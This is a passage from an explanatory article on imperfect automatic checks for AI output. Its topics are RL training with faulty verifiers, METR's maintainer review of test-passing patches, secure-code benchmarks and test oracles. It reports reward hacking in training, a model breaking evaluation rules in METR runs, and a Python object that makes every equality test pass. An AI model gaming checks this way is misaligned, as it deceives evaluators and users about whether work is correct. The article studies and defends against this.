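Iyengar's analysis shows when to rely on each of the 2024 papers. With n samples, an imperfect check lowers accuracy by at most n times the share of wrong answers it accepts, compared with a check that never accepts wrong answers. If it accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, accuracy with ten samples falls by at most one percentage point. Coverage is a reasonable estimate of real performance with a good check and few samples, but not with a weak check and many samples.

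Coverage also grows more slowly with repeated tries than the average success rate would imply. On a set of 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. The figure calculated from each problem's measured success rate is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

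Without a reliable check, the right answer can also be hard to find among the samples. On MATH, coverage eventually reaches 98%, but choosing the most common answer gets only about 43% right. Consulting several judge models doesn't necessarily help, since a third of the wrong answers in another mathematics set fooled at least six of eight judges. Iyengar recommends first labelling a small set of answers by hand to estimate how often the model is right and how often the check errs. Across several benchmarks, a plan based on such a set came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tested lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

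Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what happens with tests written by models, which are what most users would have. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) partly answers this. It generated 500 programs per task and chose one with CodeT, which looks for programs and model-written tests that agree with each other. The last column shows the best any method could have done with the same test results.

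| Benchmark | CodeT's choice correct | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 84.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 61.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 34.0% |

A better selection method could therefore gain 4 to 8 points. The remaining failures occur because none of the 500 programs is correct or, especially on BigCodeBench, because correct and incorrect programs give the same results on every generated test.

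Better selection may not raise a benchmark's scores. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a contest problem, about removing pairs of neighbouring items from a list, for which a benchmark accepted a wrong program. A selection method that avoided this program would not score higher for doing so.

### One update in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the check's results to train the model to write passing answers more often, whereas resampling leaves the model unchanged. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR widely known in 2025.

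A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the check gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The program then calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model.

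Suppose the model writes ten answers and two are right. If the check makes no mistakes, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The table shows how the check's mistakes change these values.

| Verdicts | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
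| No mistakes | +2 | – | – | −0.5 |
| One false reject | +3 | −0.33 | – | −0.33 |
| Two false rejects | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Three false accepts | +1 | – | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and two are right. If the check wrongly rejects one of the right answers, the update makes that answer less likely. If it rejects both, all ten rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question, as also happens when a question is so hard that no answer passes. Rule-based comparison of mathematical answers errs mostly by wrongly rejecting right answers.

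False accepts can train a model to give wrong answers. In the last row, accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones, and both get the same reinforcement per answer. Training therefore increases the share of answers that pass the check, but not necessarily the share that are right.

### Errors that vary at random

A model can learn from a check that makes many errors if the errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this case mathematically, using J, the share of right answers that the check accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. In this analysis, wrong answers die out whenever J is positive, and the check's errors mainly slow the process. If J is zero, training favours neither kind of answer, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace right ones.

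Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random errors in test results affect the training of Qwen3 8B, a small open model. They trained it on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated it on 90 others. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the training program randomly decided whether to reverse every test result for that group of answers. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code.

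| Chance of reversing a group's results | Best score during training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

Before training, the model scored 0.487. A run's best score can overstate its performance, so the researchers also averaged the scores from two fixed evaluations late in training. By that measure, the average drop in score was under 1 percentage point at every noise level they tested up to 20%, and 2.0 points at 30%. Results varied between runs, and a true drop of nearly 3 points is plausible at 20% noise.

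Reversing a group's results turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − e)A − eA = (1 − 2e)A. In the ten-answer example with e = 0.2, a right answer gets +2 80% of the time and −2 the other 20%, for an average of +1.2. The updates point in the right direction on average as long as e is below 50%. At 50%, the model still improved somewhat, because the noise did not affect the formatting penalty.

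Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild kind of error. Real tests usually misjudge some answers to a question and not others. When Plesner and colleagues applied 10% noise to each answer or each test result separately, the best scores were 0.85 to 0.86, compared with about 0.89 when the noise affected whole groups. They ran only two trials of each of these, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the lower scores suggest the main result is too optimistic for ordinary checks.

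They also replaced the tests with judge models, which had to predict whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. These are single runs, but they suggest that a model can improve according to a faulty judge while getting worse at the task.

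### Errors that repeat

A wrong answer that passes a deterministic check once will pass it every time, so the check's errors don't average out over time. A model trained with the check may learn to satisfy it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied a check that accepts every right answer but also always accepts certain wrong ones. The researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits according to given rules, using a check that examined only part of the result. Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, they showed the model examples of which 30% were right, 30% were wrong but passed the check, and 40% failed it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right.

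Accepted right and wrong answers earned the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain why the wrong ones came to predominate. Moya and colleagues identify two other influences. Training gives more reinforcement to a kind of answer if the model already produces it often. And updates that favour right answers over rejected ones may favour accepted wrong answers even more, because the same parameters produce all of them.

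In their simpler simulations, the result also depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Collecting more training data doesn't reveal whether a check is accepting wrong answers. Suppose a check accepts a thousand answers. The training record contains the same questions, answers and rewards whether all thousand answers are right or half are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitoring program with only this record can distinguish the two cases. The result doesn't cover a monitor with outside knowledge, such as a person who can see that an answer is absurd.

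They therefore added audits, which reveal whether individual accepted answers are correct, and used the results to steer the training updates away from wrong answers that the check had accepted. The model got 97.2% right when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Auditing a quarter brought a large improvement for a modest amount of checking, but the audits were error-free and the task was very simple. On a harder task, reviewers would make mistakes, and a random sample might miss rare errors.

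### Learning only from rejected answers

Another approach is to trust the check only when it rejects an answer. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on programming problems using only public tests, the examples that contestants can see. Before training, 20% to 67% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

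The NOPO method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The strength of the update depends on the share of answers in the group that passed, so a group in which every answer fails has no effect. Not rewarding accepted answers directly reduces the harm from false accepts but doesn't remove it, because making some answers less likely makes others more likely, including wrong ones that pass.

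The researchers report that the public tests never rejected a correct program, but this is true by definition because they count a program as correct only if it passes those tests. If a public test were wrong, NOPO would train the model to avoid correct programs.

Over five benchmarks, including one each for logic and mathematics, the smaller model's average pass@16 was 46.85% before training, 48.93% with GRPO and 52.86% with NOPO. The results for CodeContests show a trade-off:

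| Training of Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO was much better for a user who wants one answer. NOPO more often produced at least one right answer among many. However, NOPO is meant for tasks without a reliable check, where the ceiling on resampling would remove part of that gain.

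### Do random and repeated errors explain the disagreement?

The type of error in the check explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so no particular wrong answer passed reliably, whereas Moya and colleagues kept the errors fixed and the model learned to exploit them. J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, doesn't distinguish these cases. A check that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones has J = 0.95 in both. If every wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing, training discourages all of them. If one kind of wrong answer in twenty always passes, J is zero for that kind, and training doesn't favour right answers over it.

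But a check that makes the same errors every time doesn't always ruin training. The public tests in Xu and colleagues' experiments are such a check, yet GRPO raised pass@1 on CodeContests from 25.0% to 37.2%. It also slightly raised pass@16 on another benchmark, TACO, where nearly two thirds of the programs the tests accepted at the start of training were wrong.

A likely reason is that the gaps in public tests differ from problem to problem, so no single habit gets wrong programs past the tests on every problem. In Moya and colleagues' task, the same kind of wrong answer passed on every question. If so, scattered mistakes in an answer key should do less harm than a weakness that all questions share, even if both let through the same number of wrong answers.

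None of the three papers compared random and fixed errors at the same rate on the same task, so this explanation is still partly a guess. They also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues treated MBPP's three tests per problem as the truth, so their "clean" training may have rewarded some wrong programs, which their scores couldn't reveal. Xu and colleagues emphasized success over many attempts, while Moya and colleagues measured the share of individual answers that were right.

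A check with a low error rate before training can still be unsafe to train with, because the model may find a kind of wrong answer that reliably passes. Training changes which answers the model writes, so developers need to keep auditing accepted answers as training continues.

### The effect on measured ability

Outputs that satisfy a check without doing the task also distort evaluations. In June 2026, METR (2026) used its software tasks to try to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more runs that broke the evaluation's rules than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those runs.

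| Scoring of the rule-breaking runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR's standard method is to score runs where the model broke the rules as failures, which makes sense because the model didn't do the task as intended. But this could understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to succeed within the rules. Leaving those runs out avoids this problem, but doing so left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

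## Code that passes its tests but is not acceptable

Most of the tests described so far measure functional correctness, meaning whether a program returns the right results. The people who use and maintain a program usually need more. Other programmers have to be able to read and change it, its documentation has to explain how to use it, and it has to follow its project's conventions. It also shouldn't have security vulnerabilities or break other parts of the project.

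Suppose a website lets visitors type in a sum, and the server works out the answer with Python's `eval` function. This code returns 5 for 3 + 4 − 2 and would pass most ordinary tests of its arithmetic. But `eval` runs whatever Python expression it receives, so a visitor could type in one that reads private files on the server. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to introduce its benchmark for secure code.

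### Would maintainers accept the code?

A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge, that is, to add to its main code. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. (METR's false-reject figure, given earlier, comes from a side check in this study.)

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 appear to be the ones from the side check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR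 didn't tell them which.

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written patches, so METR adjusted the models' scores to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests for 60% of issues but maintainers would accept its patches for only 34%, the unadjusted gap is 26 percentage points. METR divides the maintainers' figure by the 68% human baseline, which gives 34/68 = 50%. The test score stays at 60% because all the human-written patches pass the tests, so the adjusted gap is 10 percentage points.

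Across the five models, the gap averaged 24.2 points with the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, though its averages give a figure of about 42%.

METR calculated its error margins as if the 68% were exact. That figure is based on only 47 patches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 points.

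Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't fix the issue or had bugs.
- **Other code:** the patch broke something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too long, for instance, or ignored the project's standards.

Patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue are false accepts, so part of the gap comes from weak tests, not neglected style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more that failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

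METR also asked whether the gap is growing. The table shows how far test scores exceeded maintainers' scores and how much faster test scores rose, with standard errors in brackets.

| Patches included | Average gap, in points | Difference in growth, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
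| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows a gap, but the growth figures are much less consistent. The overall difference of 9.6 points a year isn't statistically significant at the 5% level, falls by more than half when GPT-5 is left out, and has the opposite sign for scikit-learn. METR calls it weak evidence, which seems right.

The models had one attempt at each issue and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also had no access to the automatic checks their projects normally run on each change, because the patches applied to old versions of the code. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model tested, Claude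 Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current models.

### METR's smaller study from 2025

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, had suggested the same thing with much less data. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the annotation tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

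METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, two had other quality problems, and one didn't do its main job properly.

The 2025 result of zero out of four is compatible with the higher rate found in 2026. If half of all passing patches were ready to merge, a sample of four would contain no ready patches one time in 16. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests against the agent, which the 2026 maintainers didn't.

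The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch ready to merge, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15 patches. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. A developer needed three times as long as 26 minutes to do the whole task, so if that estimate is about right, the agent saved some work but didn't finish the job.

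One task shows why tests miss such problems. The function had to cut a piece out of a text while treating each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The developers' 26 tests include a family emoji and some Hindi text, but none passes an input of the wrong type. The agent's version also checks the types of its inputs, which the human version doesn't. Whether those extra checks are welcome depends on the project's conventions.

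### Code that works and code that is secure

Several benchmarks run separate functional and security tests on the same program. They count a program as secure only if it also works, because a program that does nothing can pass the security tests.

In Vero and colleagues' BaxBench, a model writes the server side of a web application. The 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote attacks for each application, and the same attacks work on every framework because they go through the application's public interface or inspect the files it leaves behind. The attacks are a complete but not sound check on security, because a successful attack proves that the application is insecure, but an application that survives them all may still be insecure.

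*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from existing Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a developer wrote with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The model has to write the feature from a description that doesn't mention the vulnerability. One task is Django's function for checking passwords. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that gave the right results but returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker could find out which usernames exist by timing the responses.

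*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSCBench, the newest of these benchmarks. LSCBench covers 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability has three tasks, in which the model writes the missing parts of a file, whole files, or a larger section of the project.

Scores on older benchmarks have risen as models have improved. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives SusVibes results for newer models, which the security company Endor Labs tested.

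| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | OpenAI o1 | 62% | 31% |
| BaxBench | OpenAI o3-mini | 61% | 37% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| SusVibes | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' version | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs' version | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |

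Wu and colleagues tested six models on LSCBench. The models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest secure score.

Endor Labs excluded tasks with overly strict tests and gave no credit for solutions it judged the model had remembered from training. If remembered solutions counted, Opus 5 would beat Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3%, so the ranking depends on how well Endor Labs can recognize remembered solutions. Progress has still been fast. The top security score in an earlier copy of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* was 24.0%, from a test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

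These low scores show that passing the functional tests is poor evidence of security on risky tasks. They don't show that models write less secure code than people do, because Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues chose tasks where a human developer had already made a security mistake, and kept only security tests that the original human code failed. That code would therefore score 0% for security. The scores are also weak evidence of how often AI-written code is insecure in general, because most programming tasks are less risky than these.

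### Did anyone ask for secure code?

Farinha argues that many of these failures come from the instructions. A model that isn't told to protect passwords may not guess that it should, even if it is able to. It is still fair to test for some of these requirements, because a competent developer would infer them without being told. If Farinha is right, telling the model about security should help, and researchers can check whether it does.

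Asking a model for secure code helps, but by very different amounts. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every LSCBench task, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share of its programs that worked hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's secure score rose by only 1.1 points. On BaxBench, naming the weaknesses that the attacks target raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 56.1% to 68.6%. On SusVibes, naming the type of weakness raised Claude Sonnet 4's score only from 11.8% to 15.1%, although the normal prompt already included a general reminder about security.

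In LSCBench's main results, models wrote working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, such as not reading past the end of a list, but in only 0.7% of attempts at tasks about protecting private information. Scores on the privacy tasks stayed very low even with the reminder. Careful programmers check the length of a list out of habit, but deciding which data to withhold requires knowing who will use the program and what they should be allowed to see.

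Asking for security can also make a program fail its functional tests. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements for each of BaxBench's 28 applications, using one framework. The number of programs that passed the functional tests fell from 26 to 21, while the number that were also secure rose from 17 to 18. One program failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test tried to register a user with the password "pass1". This was a false reject, because the task did not require programs to accept short passwords. The experiment was small, and Farinha wrote both the list of requirements and the tool that delivered it, but the individual cases are easy to follow.

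### What a program can check and what needs a reviewer

Some of these qualities are at least partly rules that a program can apply.

| Quality | What a program can check | What a reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Layout, line length, unused variables | Whether the names and structure make sense |
| Types | That a function never receives text where it needs a number | Whether the types suit the data |
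| Security | Known attacks, and libraries with known vulnerabilities | Who should have access to what |
| Speed | Time or memory used on chosen inputs | Whether faster code is worth the added complexity |
| Documentation | That it exists, and that its examples run | Whether it is clear and accurate |
| No damage elsewhere | That all the project's other tests still pass | Effects that no test covers |
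| Fit with the project | Forbidden libraries, files in the wrong place | Whether the change repeats existing code or belongs in the project at all |

Linters, which enforce style rules, and type checkers could have caught many of the formatting and type errors in METR's 2025 study. An agent can run these tools before it submits a patch, so those errors are not a deep weakness of the models.

For other qualities, a rule often captures only a sign of what people want. A checker can require a comment on every function, but it will accept useless comments. Many of the security tests that Wu and colleagues inherited from an earlier collection searched the source code for certain text, so a vulnerable program could sometimes pass if it contained the right comment. Experts replaced those tests with ones that attacked the running program. The researchers then pasted the lines of each fix into the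 vulnerable code as comments, and kept a security test only if it still rejected that code.

Static scanners, which look for vulnerabilities without running a program, are easier to apply widely than hand-written attacks, but they miss real vulnerabilities and report false ones, as Vero and colleagues point out. *RealSec-bench* (2026) uses several language models to discuss each warning and another to decide whether it is a false alarm. This may well be more accurate than the scanner alone, but it is no longer a deterministic check, because a model makes the final decision.

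Developers may also care about qualities that nobody has turned into a rule. The team behind the web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) tested models on its own tasks and found that Claude Opus 5 completed eight more runs out of 63 than Claude Opus 4.8, but some users had said they got better results from the older model. The team noted that pass rates can't show that kind of difference, and also began to report more subjective impressions.

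### Inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers are also an unreliable standard. The four in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches, all of which their own projects had merged. A test suite at least gives the same result every time, so one could argue that the gap between tests and maintainers reflects the maintainers' inconsistency as much as the quality of the code.

Inconsistency among reviewers probably doesn't explain most of the gap. The same reviewers accepted 68% of the human-written patches but, going by METR's averages, about 40% of the AI-written ones that had passed the same tests. They also rated how close each patch was to being ready, and the human-written patches averaged 90%, which suggests that many rejections were over finishing touches. But when METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half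 their test scores.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair. Maintainers could have recognized human-written patches that were already in their project, or guessed from the style that a model had written others. The human-written patches had also been through review before merging, so some of their lead may come from earlier feedback.

It is also unclear how much of the 32% rejection rate comes from inconsistent reviewing. A maintainer might have disagreed with the colleague who approved the patch years ago, applied newer, stricter standards, or been more cautious without the usual automatic checks. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the patches between them, so METR couldn't compare their verdicts on the same patch. Having two maintainers review every patch independently would show how often they disagree.

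## When correctness can be read from the output alone

Correctness can be read from the output alone when identical answers to the same task always deserve the same verdict, however they were produced. A program that receives the task and the output could then, in principle, decide whether the answer is correct. But if a careful answer and an identical guess deserve different verdicts, no check of the output can judge both correctly, because the program would receive the same input both times.

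In the Game of 24, the expression (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) is a certificate that solves the puzzle, so it should be marked correct whether the player reasoned or got lucky. Similarly, a student who copies a valid proof from a book without understanding it has still handed in a valid proof, because everything needed to check it is on the page. If the task is to justify an answer, the output has to include the justification, because a final answer alone leaves out the reasoning.

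Medical advice is harder to check from the text alone, because the text doesn't show whether the treatment will help or whether the doctor had good grounds for recommending it, and patients usually want both. Suppose two doctors tell a patient with a sore throat to take penicillin, but only one of them asked about allergies and tested for bacteria. If "correct" means that penicillin will help this patient, the recommendations are either both correct or both incorrect, depending on facts about the patient that the text doesn't contain. If "correct" means that the doctor had good grounds, only the recommendation from the doctor who asked and tested is correct, although the two are worded identically.

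A check that reads only an AI agent's final message can miss errors in what the agent did. Suppose three agents each report "Your table is booked for 7 pm on Friday." The first booked the table, the second booked it but also cancelled the user's dentist appointment, and the third did nothing. The check would give all three the same result. The usual fix is to count more as output, such as the restaurant's records and a log of the agent's actions. But then someone has to write down which side effects are acceptable, and it is hard to list them all in advance.

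### From "accepted" to "correct"

To conclude that an output is correct because a check accepted it, one needs five premises:

1. The written standard covers everything that makes an output correct.
2. The program can evaluate the whole standard at a feasible cost.
3. Any stored answers or tests are right.
4. The check gives the same verdict every time.
5. The solver can't influence the check.

If one of these is false, the output may still be correct, but the pass doesn't prove it.

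Written standards often leave something out. GitHub issues can leave out details because, as OpenAI notes, they began as part of a collaboration between people, often with long exchanges. CLEVER is a more worrying example because half of its formal specifications were wrong despite careful review. The best remedy is to test a standard before relying on it. Someone who hasn't seen the reference solution can try to meet the standard, and a tester can check whether it rejects plausible but wrong outputs. These tests find many gaps but can't prove that none are left.

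Even when the standard for a correct answer is clear, checking the answer can take too long. Suppose the task is to name a 1,000-digit number that is the product of exactly two primes. A computer can quickly make one by multiplying two 500-digit primes. But given only the product, no known method could confirm the answer in a reasonable time, because that would normally require factoring the number. Asking for the two primes as well solves this, since a program can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. Similarly, a task that asks for code can also ask for a formal proof that the code is correct. Unit tests take less effort, but they check the code only on the inputs that someone chose.

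Stored answers can be wrong even when experts write them, as with FrontierMath. One remedy is for people to recheck the key whenever several strong models agree on a different answer. AI agents can help with such reviews. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, access to the surrounding code helped the agents separate real gaps in the instructions from ambiguities that a developer could resolve. Human reviewers' judgments overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. Such review is now much cheaper, but it works best on tasks that models fail, because a model's wrong answer that happens to match a wrong key doesn't look unusual.

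A test can't be repeated if the first attempt changes the conditions for the next, as when an agent's task is to buy the last ticket for a concert. Testers can instead build an imitation of the ticket website and reset it before every attempt. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but they are about performance on the imitation, which may lack the real site's delays and pop-ups.

Finally, a solver may be able to interfere with the check itself. Python lets programmers decide what `==` means for their own objects:

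```
class Equal:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

A function can pass every test of the form `assert f(x) == y` by returning an object that is defined to equal everything. To prevent this, the grader can run the model's code in a separate process, convert the results to plain numbers or text, and do the comparison itself. It should also restore a clean copy of the tests, in case an agent has edited them. A judge model grading an essay can't be isolated from the output in this way, because it has to read the essay, which may contain text written to sway it.

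### The oracle problem

Sometimes nobody knows the right result, so a test has no stored answer to compare the output with. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) applied the term "non-testable" to programs that have no oracle (a way to tell whether an output is correct), or whose right output is too difficult to work out in practice. A climate simulation is an example, because people run it to estimate something they don't already know, such as the temperature in 2100.

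Weyuker described a partial remedy called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same task. If the programs give different results where only one can be right, at least one program is wrong, but if they agree, they may still share a mistake.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, needs only one program. The tester uses a rule that relates the correct answers for different inputs, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. Suppose a program calculates sines with the rough formula x − x³/6. For x = 1.234 it returns about 0.921, and for π − 1.234 it returns about 0.751. These should be equal, so the program is wrong.

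Passing a metamorphic test proves much less. A program that always returned 0 would satisfy the sine rule, and so would one that calculated sin 3x by mistake. Adding the rule sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1 catches the first program but not the second. Checking a single known value, sin(π/6) = 1/2, catches both.

The same idea works for programs that don't calculate numbers. If someone searches a booking website for hotels in Sydney and then adds a price limit, the new results should be a subset of the old ones. But a website that omitted half the city's hotels from both searches would still pass this check.

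### Programs that disagree

Language models make pseudo-oracles cheap, because a model can write many programs for the same task. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measure how often such programs disagree. They define two probabilities for each task:

- The error, E, is the chance that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong result on a random input.
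- The incoherence, I, is the chance that two independently chosen programs give different results on a random input.

Two programs for the same task can disagree only if at least one is wrong. The probability that they disagree, I, is therefore at most twice the probability that a single program is wrong, E (I ≤ 2E). So if pairs of programs disagree 12% of the time, the error rate is at least 6%.

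The researchers tested 16 models on HumanEval and the cleaner version of MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement revealed an average of 66% of the HumanEval tasks and 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model's programs made some error. The abstract describes this as two thirds of incorrect programs, but the calculation counts tasks. There were no false alarms. This follows from the inequality as long as each input has only one right output, but if a task asked for any anagram of a word, two correct programs could disagree.

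More programs raise the detection rate, as these results for GPT-4o show:

| Programs per task | MBPP tasks with errors detected | HumanEval tasks with errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Going from 10 programs to 50 raised the cost of the MBPP test from about $9 to $44. Raising the randomness of the model's choices from the lowest setting to the highest also increased the detection rate on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Using 100 times as many test inputs raised it only from 68% to 74%.

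Agreement among programs from one model is weak evidence that they are correct. On MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, they gave wrong results 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%. Programs from one model can all contain the same mistake, for instance if the model misreads a vague description the same way every time.

Ranking the 16 models by disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them with reference solutions (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). Valentin and colleagues conclude that disagreement can reliably replace reference solutions for comparing models. That seems reasonable when developers aren't trying to do well on the measure, but risky for a public ranking, because a model that wrote the same wrong program every time would show no disagreement and get a perfect score.

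### Correct answers from memory

Suppose one model works out how to fix a bug, while another remembers the developers' fix from its training data and submits the same patch. Both patches are correct and equally useful to the project's users. But people usually treat a benchmark score as a prediction of how well a model will fix new bugs, and the remembered patch is poor evidence of that. The score can therefore mislead people about the model's ability even when the check grades every patch correctly.

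This has happened on SWE-bench Verified. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the Django project, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django might have added that parameter around version 4.1.

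OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 knew the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to find out what the other model remembered. A judge model rated the replies, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI published one example for each model:

| Model | Information in the prompt | What the model reproduced |
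|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of a sentence from the description | The exact condition that the fix added, with its class and method |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and topic | The four lines of code that the fix changed, and the comment above them word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID only | Details of the description and the new rule for valid usernames |

These examples prove that each model had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how much the models' scores depended on memory, because OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected.

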